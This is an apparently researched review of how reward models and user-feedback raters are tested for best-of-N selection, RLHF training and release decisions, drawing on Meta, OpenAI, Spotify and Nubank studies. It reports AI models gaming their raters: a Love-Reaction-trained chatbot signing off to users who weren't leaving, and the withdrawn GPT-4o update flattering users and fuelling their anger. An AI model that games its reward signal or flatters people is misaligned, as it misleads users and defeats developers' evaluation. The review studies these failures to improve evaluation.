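In Landesberg's main test, GPT-5 scored four replies to each of 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena. The system kept the highest-scoring reply and broke ties at random. All four replies came from Llama models, and two came from the same model with the same instructions, so the four were often close in quality.

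GPT-5 picked the best reply on only 31.6% of prompts, compared with about 25% for random guessing, even though its overall correlation with the reference labels was 0.47.

Missing the best reply costs little if the chosen one is nearly as good. Landesberg therefore also measures recovery, the share of the possible gain that the judge achieves:

recovery = (quality of the judge's picks − quality of random picks) / (quality of the best replies − quality of random picks)

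Each quality here is an average over prompts. Recovery is 0% for a judge that does no better than chance and 100% for one that always picks the best reply. GPT-5's recovery was 21.0%.

In the earlier example of four replies with true quality 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68, choosing the best reply gains an average of 0.1575 over picking at random. The table shows how much of that gain different judges would recover.

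| Replies that get the judge's top score | Expected quality | Recovery |
|---|---|---|
| All four | 0.743 | 0% |
| 0.90, 0.70 and 0.69 | 0.763 | 13% |
| 0.90 and 0.70 | 0.800 | 37% |
| 0.90 only | 0.900 | 100% |
| 0.70 only | 0.700 | −27% |

The judges in the second and third rows lose most of the gain just by failing to separate the best reply from the others, even if they never rank a worse reply above a better one. GPT-5 had this problem too, giving both replies the same score in 66.5% of pairs. In pairs where neither its scores nor the labels were tied, it agreed with the labels 67.6% of the time.

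### Agreement between prompts and within prompts

A little algebra explains how a correlation of 0.47 can go with such poor choices. Write each of the judge's scores as the average for that prompt plus a deviation from the average, and do the same for the labels. The deviations sum to zero within each prompt, so they don't correlate with the averages. The overall correlation then splits into two parts:

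overall r = r between prompts × √(B₁ × B₂) + r within prompts × √(W₁ × W₂)

B₁ and B₂ are the shares of the judge's and the labels' variance that lie between prompts. W₁ and W₂ are the shares that lie within prompts.

In Landesberg's data, 74% of the variance in the judge's scores and 81% of the variance in the labels lay between prompts. The overall correlation therefore weights the correlation between prompts by √(0.74 × 0.81), or about 0.77, and the correlation within prompts by √(0.26 × 0.19), or about 0.22. The correlation within prompts was 0.27, so it contributed only 0.27 × 0.22, or 0.06, to the overall 0.47. The other 0.41 came from agreement between the judge's scores and the labels about which prompts had good replies.

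If those shares stayed fixed, the overall correlation would be 0.41 for a judge that couldn't tell apart replies to the same prompt and 0.63 for a judge whose deviations matched the labels perfectly. The first judge's recovery would be 0% and the second's 100%, but the correlation that developers usually report would differ by only 0.22.

Landesberg tested five other judges on 500 of the prompts, and all five had a higher correlation overall than within prompts.

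| Judge | Overall r | r within prompts | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 47.7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 43.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 23.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 18.6% |

A stronger judge can evidently do much better than GPT-5 did. But the reference labels came with the dataset, and Landesberg describes them as proxies for true quality, so a judge that shared their biases would look better than it is.

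Calibrating these judges' scores to fit the labels raised the overall correlation by about 23% on average but didn't improve selection, with recovery falling slightly, by 0.3 percentage points. Rescaling keeps the scores in the same order and leaves ties tied, so it can't identify the better of two tied replies. A developer who calibrates a satisfaction rater to each user's scale, as Wang and colleagues did, shouldn't expect the calibration to make it select better replies.

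Landesberg also estimates how much agreement within prompts a developer needs. When choosing from four replies, a correlation of about 0.42 should give 50% recovery, and 0.76 should give 75%. These thresholds are rough. By the same estimate, a correlation of 0.17 should give 25% recovery, but GPT-5 recovered only 21.0% with a correlation of 0.27.

### Asking the judge to compare replies

Showing GPT-5 two replies together greatly reduced its ties and raised recovery on Landesberg's 7,000 pairs from 21.1% to 61.2%. The improvement is probably real because GPT-5 judged the same pairs both ways, but the 500 pairs with a deliberately unhelpful reply inflate both figures.

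Easy comparisons can greatly inflate these statistics. When Landesberg added the unhelpful replies to the main data, the overall correlation of the separate scores rose from 0.47 to 0.82 and recovery rose from 21.0% to 67.2%, even though GPT-5 was no better at choosing between the original replies. Easy pairs also have a disproportionate effect on recovery because it depends on the size of the quality gap, which is large in these pairs.

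A stricter test gave the opposite result. Two judges compared every pair among four replies, and the system combined the six verdicts to pick a winner.

| Judge | Prompts | Recovery with separate scores | Recovery with six comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 100 | 26.2% | 12.3% |
| GPT-5 | 40 | 79.8% | 68.6% |

The comparisons used at least twice as many tokens and led to worse choices. However, the samples are small, and GPT-5's result of 79.8% is far above its 21.0% in the main test, so the prompts or labels must differ a lot. Direct comparison still looks like the better method for choosing between two replies. For four or more, a developer should try both methods on the same prompts.

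Another way to break ties is to score each reply several times and average the results. In a pilot on 500 prompts, scoring each reply five times raised the share of correct choices from 48.4% to 51.4% and took 20 calls per prompt. Landesberg then simulated a method that repeated the scoring only for the top two replies, and only when their scores were close. It reached 51.0% with an average of 7.7 calls per prompt.

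### Benchmark scores and best-of-N results

Malik and colleagues tested whether reward models that score higher on RewardBench 2 also select better replies. They had one assistant write 16 replies to each question from seven tests, covering mathematics, coding, factual knowledge and instruction following. Each of 113 reward models then picked one of the 16 replies to each question. The reward models' average scores on RewardBench 2 correlated at 0.87 with the average quality of their picks.

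This is consistent with Landesberg's results. The correlation of 0.47 there measures how closely one judge's scores follow the labels, while the 0.87 measures whether raters with higher benchmark scores tend to select better replies. If three raters score 50, 60 and 70 on a benchmark and recover 10%, 15% and 20% of the possible gain, the correlation across raters is 1, even though all three select badly.

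RewardBench 2 is also a better guide to selection than an overall correlation. Except on the Ties prompts, the rater chooses between replies to the same prompt, so it can't raise its score by recognising which prompts are easy.

The correlation of 0.87 is probably due in part to the wide range of raters. Malik and colleagues list individual results for 17 of them, including three very weak ones. Without those three, the published figures give a correlation of about 0.66. Two raters that scored 65.6 and 66.7 on the benchmark selected replies about as well as one that scored 42.0.

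Malik and colleagues used Tulu 3 8B SFT, a fairly weak open model, as the assistant because stronger models got too many of the questions right. When most of the 16 replies are correct, even a poor rater usually picks a correct one. The benchmark may therefore be less useful to a developer whose assistant is already good at the task.

The benchmark's replies may also be easier to tell apart than those a rater would choose from in practice. Landesberg applied the same measure to 300 RewardBench 2 prompts and found a recovery of 86.7%. On mathematics answers from PPE, where a model had made the errors while trying to answer correctly, recovery was 31.8%.

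In the test closest to ordinary best-of-N selection, GPT-4.1-mini chose among four replies that one Llama model had written to each prompt. Its scores had an overall correlation of 0.70 with those of a stronger judge, but its recovery was only 2.2%. That figure is very uncertain because the test had 24 prompts, but it shows why a developer should test a rater on the replies it will have to choose from.

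These experiments are still needed when a personalised benchmark is available. Ma and colleagues reported only modest rank correlations between raters' scores on Personalized RewardBench and how well the raters worked when used to select answers and train models.

### Training on the rater's scores

Malik and colleagues also trained an assistant with each of the 17 listed raters, using proximal policy optimization (PPO), an RLHF algorithm. They penalized each assistant for drifting far from its starting point.

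Every run started from Tulu 3 8B SFT, which averaged 54.1 on nine tests of skills such as mathematics and coding. The table groups the raters by how closely they matched this assistant. The table's last two columns use different sets of tests, so their numbers aren't comparable with each other.

| Raters | Number | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 selection | After PPO training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same lineage, similar training prompts | 9 | 49.8–68.7 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
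| Same lineage, very weak | 3 | 6.1–42.0 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
| Same lineage, other training prompts | 2 | 65.6–66.7 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Different lineage | 3 | 69.4–72.9 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |

Lineage here means the sequence of fine-tuning steps that produced a model. The raters in the last row started from Meta's Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, and the others started from Ai2's Tulu models. These starting models all descend from the same base model, Llama 3.1 8B, so even raters from the same model family can count as mismatched.

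Among the nine well-matched raters, a higher benchmark score didn't lead to a better assistant. The best result, 60.7, came from a rater that scored 55.6 on RewardBench 2. The benchmark did identify the very weak raters, one of which cut the assistant's average to 38.0.

The three mismatched Llama raters had the highest benchmark scores and selected the best replies, but they were poor for training. Training with the top scorer, at 72.9, raised the assistant's average only from 54.1 to 54.5, the worst result among the 14 raters that weren't very weak. Across those 14, higher benchmark scores tended to go with worse training results (a correlation of about −0.72 in the published figures).

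The reason isn't clear, but a rater from the same lineage as the assistant may be better at judging the kinds of reply the assistant writes. Malik and colleagues also found that raters slightly favour replies from the model they started from. They suggest applying the training recipe of a top-scoring rater to one's own model instead of using the published rater directly.

The evidence comes from one assistant and one set of training prompts, though Malik and colleagues repeated the mismatched runs with a weaker penalty and found the same gap. They reported the best version of the assistant from each run, so the results don't show any later decline from over-optimization. A developer training for satisfaction would need new user ratings to know which version to keep.

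### Training judged by human votes

People's votes reflect satisfaction more closely than tests of mathematics or coding do. Frick and colleagues used nine popular raters to train copies of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and had Chatbot Arena users compare the resulting models. Each rater chose the best of 16 replies to each of 8,000 prompts, and the researchers paired that reply with another from the same set. They then trained the models on these pairs with direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes the preferred reply in each pair more likely relative to the other.

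The researchers collected 12,190 votes. The highest-scoring assistant had an Arena score of 1216, compared with 1178 for the untrained model, a gap that corresponds to winning about 55% of votes between the two. Four of the nine assistants, each trained with a different well-regarded rater, scored between 1172 and 1176. These scores are slightly below the untrained model's, but the difference is within the margin of error of about ten points, so voters detected no improvement.

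A rater's accuracy on PPE's human votes best predicted its assistant's score, with a correlation of 0.77. With only nine raters, the 95% interval runs from about 0.2 to 0.95. Frick and colleagues also compared many measures, so the top result is probably partly due to luck. Counting only the rater's weakest categories raised the correlation slightly, to 0.80. Frick and colleagues suggest that an assistant can exploit a weakness in any area during training.

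Some measures of how well a rater ranked whole assistants barely correlated with the training results. A satisfaction rater could therefore pass a ranking test, like the check suggested earlier for PersTurnBench, and still be a poor choice for training.

The votes also suggest that a mismatch between rater and assistant isn't always harmful. InternLM2-7B-Reward belongs to a different model family from Llama, but the assistant it helped train scored 1204. In this experiment, each rater judged a fixed set of replies once. A mismatch may do more harm under PPO, because the assistant keeps writing new replies and can drift towards ones the rater misjudges.

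### Scores that barely differ

Ranking accuracy considers only the order of the scores, but training also uses the differences between them. In a simple form of policy-gradient training, the family of methods that includes PPO, the push on each reply is

push = probability of the reply × (its score − the average score)

A positive push makes the reply more likely. The average weights each score by how often the assistant writes that reply. Suppose an assistant is equally likely to write a good reply and a bad one. One rater scores them 4.1 and 4.0, and another scores them 5 and 1. Both raters score the good reply higher, but the push on it is 0.025 with the first rater and 1 with the second.

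Razin and colleagues showed in 2025 that training slows when a rater gives an assistant's replies very similar scores. Training can therefore be slow even with an accurate rater. The same rater may also work better for training one assistant than another, because the spread of scores depends on the replies the assistant writes.

If the differences between reply scores are too small on every prompt, a developer can multiply all the scores by a constant. This works less well when a rater separates replies on some prompts but not on others, and it can't help when the scores are identical. If a satisfaction rater gives all the sampled replies to a prompt a 4, the assistant learns nothing from that prompt, even if users would have rated the replies from 2 to 5.

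A developer can easily check this before training by sampling several of the assistant's replies to each prompt and counting how often the rater gives them all the same score.

### Errors that training can tolerate

Some of a rater's mistakes hardly affect training, and a few can even speed it up. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) analyses which mistakes matter. A wrong score for a reply the assistant almost never writes has little effect, because a score's influence on training depends on the reply's probability. Ranking one bad reply above another usually does little harm if both score below the average, since training tends to make both less likely.

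In one of the simulations, a rater's error helps. The best reply has a true score of 1 but only a 5% chance of appearing. A mediocre reply has a true score of 0.8 and a 50% chance, and several bad replies, each with a true score of −1, share the remaining 45%. The table shows the first push on each reply, calculated with the true scores and again with a rater that wrongly gives the mediocre reply −1.

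| Reply | Probability | Push with true scores | Push with the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 5% | +0.05 | +0.095 |
| Mediocre | 50% | +0.40 | −0.05 |
| Bad replies, combined | 45% | −0.45 | −0.045 |

With the true scores, training pushes the assistant eight times as hard towards the mediocre reply as towards the best one. In the simulation, the assistant settled on the mediocre reply and then improved very slowly. With the error, it moved directly towards the best reply. Shang and colleagues prove that the delay can be arbitrarily long if the best reply is rare enough at the start.

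The proof covers a simplified model with a single prompt, but the researchers saw a similar effect in real training. They trained Qwen3-1.7B to follow two instructions at once, one of which it already followed much more often than the other. When it earned half the reward for each instruction, it learned only the easier one. When it earned a reward only for following both, it learned both in about half of the runs and neither in the rest. Giving mediocre replies less reward is therefore risky if the assistant rarely writes a good one.

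Shang and colleagues use these ideas to define harm-aware accuracy. Ordinary accuracy counts an error whenever the rater scores a wrong reply at least as high as the right one. Harm-aware accuracy does not count that error if the rater scores every wrong reply below the average score of the assistant's own replies to that prompt.

Suppose the assistant's replies average 3.5 and the rater gives the right reply a 2. If the highest-scored wrong reply gets a 3, the result is an error under ordinary accuracy but not under harm-aware accuracy. If that reply gets a 4, the result is an error under both. Harm-aware accuracy can be too lenient, because a rater that scored every test reply below the assistant's average would get 100%.

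The researchers trained four small assistants with each of 13 raters. They used a separate reward model, ArmoRM, in place of people's true preferences. Harm-aware accuracy usually predicted the assistants' improvement better than ordinary accuracy did, but the correlations stayed below 0.4 and some were negative.

The researchers measured those accuracies on prompts from the training set. Accuracy predicted improvement less well when they instead measured it on RewardBench 2 prompts and used ArmoRM to pick the correct replies. The table gives rank correlations between ordinary accuracy and improvement, calculated from the published figures.

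| Assistant | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| OLMo-2-1B-SFT | −0.89 |
| Llama 3.2 1B Instruct | −0.40 |
| Llama 3.2 3B Instruct | −0.24 |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | +0.18 |

With 13 raters, only the figure for OLMo is clearly different from zero. None of the four figures is evidence that a developer could use these scores to choose a rater for training. The rater with the highest official RewardBench 2 score, 84.1, was among the four least helpful for every assistant.

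A rater's effect can depend heavily on the assistant it trains. InternLM2-1.8B-Reward improved OLMo more than any other rater did, but it made Llama 3.2 1B much worse. A GPT judge preferred the trained Llama to the original in only 0.9% of comparisons, compared with at least 69.5% when any other rater was used. The rater's accuracy on the training prompts was 82.8% in both cases, because ordinary accuracy doesn't depend on which assistant the rater trains.

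### Right choices for the wrong reasons

A rater can also pick the better reply for a reason that would mislead an assistant in training. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user says a presentation went terribly. The judge correctly prefers a sympathetic reply to a clinical one, but its stated reason is the bullet points. An assistant trained on many such judgments might learn to write more bullet points instead of showing sympathy.

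Lai and colleagues compared two judges that explain their choices, RRM-32B and Qwen3-14B. The judges were almost equally accurate on HelpSteer3, a dataset of human preferences (74.7% and 74.1%), and on RewardBench 2 (88.5% and 87.9%). The researchers then used each judge in a separate run to train the same assistant, Qwen3-8B. The scores the judges gave the assistant rose steadily in both runs, but its performance on other tests improved with Qwen3-14B and collapsed with RRM-32B.

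The judges' explanations were less alike than their choices. On HelpSteer3, 59.0% of RRM-32B's correct choices came with an unsound reason, compared with 40.0% of Qwen3-14B's. Counting a choice as correct only if its reason is also sound gives

accuracy with sound reasons = accuracy × (1 − share of correct choices with unsound reasons)

This is 30.6% for RRM-32B and 44.5% for Qwen3-14B. The table shows how the two kinds of accuracy correlated with assistants' performance after training.

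| Benchmark | Accuracy | Accuracy with sound reasons |
|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 0.37 | 0.95 |
| RewardBench 2 | 0.38 | 0.92 |
| PPE human votes | 0.22 | 0.96 |

The contrast is large, but it seems to rest on only seven raters and depends heavily on one of them, RRM-32B. The published figures for the other six give correlations of 0.65 to 0.81 for plain accuracy and 0.81 to 0.92 for accuracy with sound reasons. Checking the reasons still seems worthwhile, but plain accuracy was a much better guide than it appears from the table.

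Lai and colleagues' method for deciding which reasons were sound is also somewhat circular. They used Gemini 3 Pro both to write the reference reasons and to check whether each judge's explanation matched them, so a valid but different reason could count as unsound. They did compare Gemini's decisions with those of human annotators.

They also trained their own judges, including one that learned only from whether its choices were correct. Training Qwen3-8B with that judge raised its score on WildBench, a test of general requests, from 72.8 to 84.3, but lowered its score on the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition, from 67.6 to 58.3. A developer who relied on one overall test score, or measured only how well people liked the assistant's chat replies, could miss a loss like this.

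A similar check on a satisfaction rater should cover its written explanation as well as the reason it picks from a list. In the anniversary gift case, only the explanation showed that the rater had drawn on unrelated conversations.

### What a benchmark score supports for each use

For best-of-N selection, a developer can reasonably use scores on a benchmark like RewardBench 2 to draw up a shortlist of raters. The developer then needs to find out how much each one would improve the assistant's own replies. To do this, the developer can have the assistant write four replies to each of a few hundred prompts and ask the person who wrote each prompt to rate all four, in random order. The developer can calculate each rater's recovery directly from these ratings, and can reuse the rated replies to test any new rater.

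A very low benchmark score is a good reason not to train with a rater, but small score differences between decent raters mean little. Short training trials with two or three raters, including one from the assistant's own lineage, are a better way to choose between them, with new user ratings collected at intervals. If the rater's scores keep rising while users' ratings level off or fall, training should stop.

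None of these experiments supports using a benchmark score to decide whether a rater can compare two assistants fairly. Deciding that requires user ratings of several assistants. A benchmark score also can't justify approving an assistant for release, because it doesn't test the rater's cutoff.

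## Evidence from deployed assistants

Once an assistant has users, its operator can run a live test (or A/B test), which randomly gives some users a new version and others the current one, then compares how the two groups behave. Operators with a record of past live tests can also run a backtest, which checks whether a rater's scores would have predicted the results. If the scores would have predicted them well, the backtest is the closest thing to direct evidence that the rater can stand in for users, but it covers only the kinds of change the operator has already tried.

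### A rater that predicts Love Reactions

People who use Meta's AI chatbot can press and hold a reply to add a heart emoji, which Meta calls a Love Reaction. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, built a rater that predicts whether a reply will get one. They wanted a signal that was easy to interpret, common enough to train on and related to long-term satisfaction. To check the link to satisfaction, they tested whether new users' feedback on their first day predicted retention, defined as still being active 8 to 14 days later.

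When the share of hearts was ten percentage points higher, the odds of retention were 8% higher. The same difference in thumbs up went with 5% higher odds, and the same difference in thumbs down with 7% lower odds. The analysis controlled for how much people used the chatbot on the first day, but it can't show that replies that earned hearts made anyone stay. Cheerful people may give more hearts and also be more likely to keep using new apps.

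Only about 0.1% of messages get a heart, so Han and colleagues raised the share to 10% in their million training examples. Each example contained a reply, up to ten turns of earlier conversation, and a label for whether the reply got a heart. On 5,000 later conversations, the rater reached an AUROC of 0.85, meaning that it scores a randomly chosen reply with a heart above a randomly chosen reply without one 85% of the time. The two replies usually come from different conversations, and hearts are concentrated in certain kinds of conversation, such as bonding with the AI, so some of the 0.85 probably comes from recognising affectionate conversations.

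Before training with the rater, Han and colleagues ran a backtest on ten versions of the chatbot. They scored each version's replies to the same 10,000 prompts. The average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in Love Reactions when each version went live. Even with only ten versions, the 95% interval is about 0.80 to 0.99.

Han and colleagues conclude that an operator could use the rater to block releases that would reduce Love Reactions, alongside separate checks of helpfulness, factuality and safety. Those other checks are essential because the rater was poor at telling true replies from false ones, and it sometimes gave low scores to valid refusals because users rarely love a refusal. Filtering the training data barely reduced this bias, so the researchers relied on a separate safety rater to counteract it.

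### Training on the same rater

Han and colleagues then trained three versions of Llama 3 70B with raters for helpfulness, safety and Love Reactions, changing only the weight on the Love rater between versions. They tested each version live on about a million prompts.

| Weight on the Love rater | Change in Love Reactions | Helpfulness score | Safety violations | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
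| 0 | – | 1.53 | 11.4% | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 1.46 | 12.8% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | 1.28 | 12.7% | 2.8% |

Han and colleagues describe the declines in helpfulness as 4% and 16%, but the scores come from a reward model whose scale has no fixed zero, so percentages mean little. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a gap of 0.25 means people would prefer the untreated version's reply about 56% of the time, a noticeable but not severe loss.

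The "bye" column shows a stranger problem. The most heavily trained model started saying goodbye to users who weren't leaving. When one user kept typing gibberish, it answered each message by wishing them well and signing off. In the training data, replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get a heart, because people often leave one at the end of a pleasant chat. Both Love-trained versions also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

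Needless goodbyes probably explain little of the 28%. They appeared in about 2% more replies, and if each was twice as likely as average to get a heart, they would raise the total by only about 2%. Most of the gain probably came from the models' more cheerful tone. The largest increases were in role-play, relationship support and casual chat.

The backtest couldn't have revealed the goodbye problem, because nobody had optimized the ten earlier versions for this rater. In those versions, goodbyes presumably appeared mostly when a conversation was ending, so using them to predict hearts did little harm. Once training rewarded goodbyes, the model also produced them in conversations that weren't ending.

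The rater still predicted hearts fairly well after training. Its average scores rose by 18% and 33%, both within the live tests' margins of error, though those margins are wide and would be wider if the calculation accounted for one person writing many prompts. But the connection between hearts and satisfaction weakened, and predicting hearts more accurately would not have fixed that. A developer who plans to train on a rater should therefore backtest it on models trained that way, and read their replies as well as count reactions.

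### Over-optimization in Meta's character chats

Another Meta team saw a rater's scores rise while use of the product fell. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 successive models for chatbots that play characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. After the public launch in July 2024, the team tested each of the eight new versions live for seven days. The tests measured engagement breadth, which reflects how regularly people used the chatbots, and depth, which reflects how much people used them if they used them at all.

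Seven of the eight versions, all but version 12, improved engagement. On prompts from real users, the reward model preferred version 12's replies to the previous version's 70.7% of the time, compared with 50% to 65% typically for successful versions. But in the live test, breadth barely changed (+0.05%) and depth fell by 2.9%.

On prompts from internal testing, the reward model had preferred version 12 only 43.7% of the time, which was a warning sign. Nie and colleagues now watch for gaps between the two figures and try to keep the win rate below 65%. One failure among eight releases is too little evidence for other developers to adopt that limit. Treating an unusually large improvement in the rater's score with suspicion seems more likely to work elsewhere.

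The team also decided against using predictions of thumbs up and similar signals directly in reinforcement learning. Users often skipped the thumb when the assistant asked a clarifying question and clicked it after the final answer, so a model trained on these clicks favoured long replies over questions. Users also tended to click at the end of a conversation, where flattery and good wishes are common. Much the same happened with Love Reactions. The team still used some of the predictions to help choose replies for its training data.

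Correcting the rater doesn't always correct the assistant's behavior. In one experiment, researchers removed every emoji from replies before the reward model scored them, so it couldn't reward emojis. The average number of emojis per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps, apparently because the assistant copied the style of earlier messages in the conversation.

Raters can also become outdated quickly. A reward model trained on data up to September 2024 chose the preferred reply 60.8% of the time on September's interactive chats but only 50.3% on October's, which is no better than guessing. Adding the October data to its training raised accuracy on October's chats to 64.4%. A backtest from last year may therefore be a poor guide to a rater's accuracy on this year's assistant.

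### What a backtest has to show

A rater that agrees with human labels may still fail to predict the effect of an update. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (Schultzberg, 2026), a study from Spotify, argues that developers should compare changes in the offline score with changes in the live result, checking how often an update that raises the score also improves the result.

A fairly accurate judge can score an improved assistant lower than the version it replaces. Suppose an update raises the share of good replies from 63% to 65%. The judge passes 90% of the old version's good replies but only 87% of the new version's, perhaps because the new style is unfamiliar, and it wrongly passes 5% of bad replies from either version. The share of all replies that it passes then falls from 58.55% to 58.30%.

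Random error in the offline scores and live results can hide a real relationship between them in a backtest. In one of Schultzberg's examples, a true correlation of 0.77 would appear as 0.49. Pooling different kinds of change can also create a false correlation. Schultzberg constructs two groups of updates, with offline and live effects unrelated within each, but the pooled data have a correlation of 0.90. This could happen if big model upgrades raised both numbers and small prompt edits raised neither. The pooled correlation would then not help a developer decide which prompt edits to release.

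Even with a good rater, most decisions still need a live test. In the example with a true correlation of 0.77, Schultzberg calculates a rule that releases an update without a live test only if the chance that it does no good is at most 10%. The rule releases 14% of updates, rejects 6% and sends the other 80% to a live test. Updates that skip the test produce no live results that could reveal the rule's mistakes, so Schultzberg recommends testing a random sample of them.

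### Three backtests from 2026

Meta has published the largest of these backtests. In *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions*, Li, Nath and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier to predict whether a user would return within six hours of a session. They used it to score assistants on 4,832 fixed conversations, then converted the score differences into predicted effects on engagement. The conversion also used other information, including whether the new model was in a higher or lower capability tier than the current one.

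The researchers finalized the method and then applied it to 113 comparisons from eight later live tests. The method made a prediction only when its interval excluded zero. They counted a prediction as correct if the live test showed a statistically significant effect in the same direction.

| Models compared | Comparisons | Method | Correct | Wrong direction | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same tier | 78 | Classifier alone | 23 | 0 | 63.0% |
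| Same tier | 78 | Full method | 25 | 0 | 66.7% |
| Different tiers | 35 | Classifier alone | 1 | 31 | 3.0% |
| Different tiers | 35 | Full method | 33 | 0 | 97.1% |

Overall, the full method's F1 was 81.1%, compared with 34.3% for the classifier alone. Nearly all of the difference came from comparisons between tiers, where the classifier alone almost always got the direction wrong. In an earlier batch of tests, tier information was enough to correct the direction. Tier information can't help a developer choose between two versions in the same tier, where the full method was not clearly better than the classifier alone.

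The same-tier result is still useful because the method found 25 of the 33 significant live effects and never predicted the wrong direction, although it also predicted 17 effects that were not significant in the live tests. Li and colleagues made the predictions before the live tests but chose how to analyse them afterwards. They recommend the method for deciding which versions to test live, not which to release.

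On a separate set of 157 comparisons, the full method reached an F1 of 72.4%. Five other evaluators in use at the company, a mix of model-based judges and rule-based checks, reached at most 46.7%. They may still be good raters of quality, since the live tests measured engagement.

*Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (Gupta, Pacheco and colleagues, 2026) describes how the bank Nubank tested LLM judges for customer support. The judges had to reach a minimum level of agreement with people before anyone relied on them. Gupta and colleagues report that offline scores correlated strongly with live results. In a live test of an assistant for card deliveries, the net promoter score (the percentage of customers who would recommend the service minus the percentage of critics) was 37 points higher than for earlier versions.

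A later Nubank study, *Screen Before You Serve* (Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues, 2026), replaced real customers with simulated ones for the first round of testing. LLM judges scored simulated and real conversations for four deployed versions, and the two sets of scores were highly correlated, though four versions are very few. Because the same judges scored both sets, the comparison tests the simulated customers, not whether the judges agree with real customers.

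The live results are more informative. An assistant developed with the simulations had a recommendation score 36.69 points higher than the one it replaced. The team later used over 16,000 simulated conversations to choose a new underlying model. In a live test, that model raised the share of sessions resolved without a request for human help by 8.82 percentage points, with no significant change in the recommendation score.

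These results show that the screening let through some very good assistants, but not how many good ones it rejected, because customers never used those. Gupta and colleagues point out that an operator can raise the recommendation score by passing difficult cases to human staff, so the score needs to be read alongside the share of cases the assistant resolves.

### The withdrawal of a GPT-4o update

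OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, on April 25, 2025, and began withdrawing it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model had become noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs up and thumbs down. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward signal that had been limiting sycophancy. The company thought the thumbs data had probably amplified the problem, since users sometimes favour agreeable replies. It did not publish an experiment that separated the effects of the changes, so how much the thumbs data contributed is uncertain.

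Offline evaluations had generally looked good, and the small group of users in the live test seemed to like the model, but some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off. The company had no test for sycophancy in its release process, and it gave the positive results more weight than the testers' impressions, which it later called the wrong decision.

*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, adds details from current and former employees. In the live tests, users preferred this version's replies and were more likely to return to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone objected that this version was too eager to validate people and keep them talking.

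The two accounts differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI says that its hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy, but three employees told the Times that the tone team had set up a Slack channel to discuss it. If the employees are right, the company had identified the problem before release but had no measurement of it to weigh against the favourable test results.

OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when live tests look good. It also planned to give more weight to hands-on testing and to let volunteers try some models early. In an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give much more weight to long-term satisfaction.

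Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that after withdrawing the update, the company went back to a version from late March that was also sycophantic, because an older one would have lost improvements in maths, science and coding. A new sycophancy test that compared each model only with its predecessor could have passed a model that was just as sycophantic.

### What live tests miss

Live tests can measure things that scores on a fixed set of replies cannot, such as whether people come back the next day or give up and ask for a human. They also expose raters that fail on a new kind of model. Without live tests, Meta might not have learned that its engagement classifier got the direction wrong in 53 comparisons across two batches of tests.

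A live test can detect a harm only if someone measures it. OpenAI estimated from a sample of conversations that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. At that rate, a live test with a million people in each group would include about 700 such users per group, enough to detect a rise of roughly 15%. A test that recorded only thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings and return visits would miss that rise no matter how many people took part.

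Harms that users like, such as the side-taking that Cheng and colleagues studied, are even harder to detect because they can look like successes on the usual measures. Giving more weight to long-term satisfaction may not solve this if the operator measures it by return visits, since the sycophantic GPT-4o also did better on those.

Frequent use can be a warning sign. OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology followed 981 people for a month, and those who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Heavy use may not have caused this, since lonely people may turn to a chatbot more often. Either way, an operator can't assume that a model is better for people because they spend more time with it. Li and colleagues give the same warning about their own measure, since someone may return within six hours because the last answer didn't help.

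Many live tests are also short. Meta's tests lasted seven days, which may be too little time for someone to become dependent on a chatbot or act on bad advice. An operator could keep a small random group on the old version for several months, then survey that group and users of the new version about their wellbeing. This would cost more than counting clicks, and the users who are doing worst might not answer.

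Developers still face pressure to use simpler measures. GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o as the default in August 2025, was less validating, and outside experts found it safer for people in distress, but some users complained that it was colder. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily active users by 5% before the end of the year.
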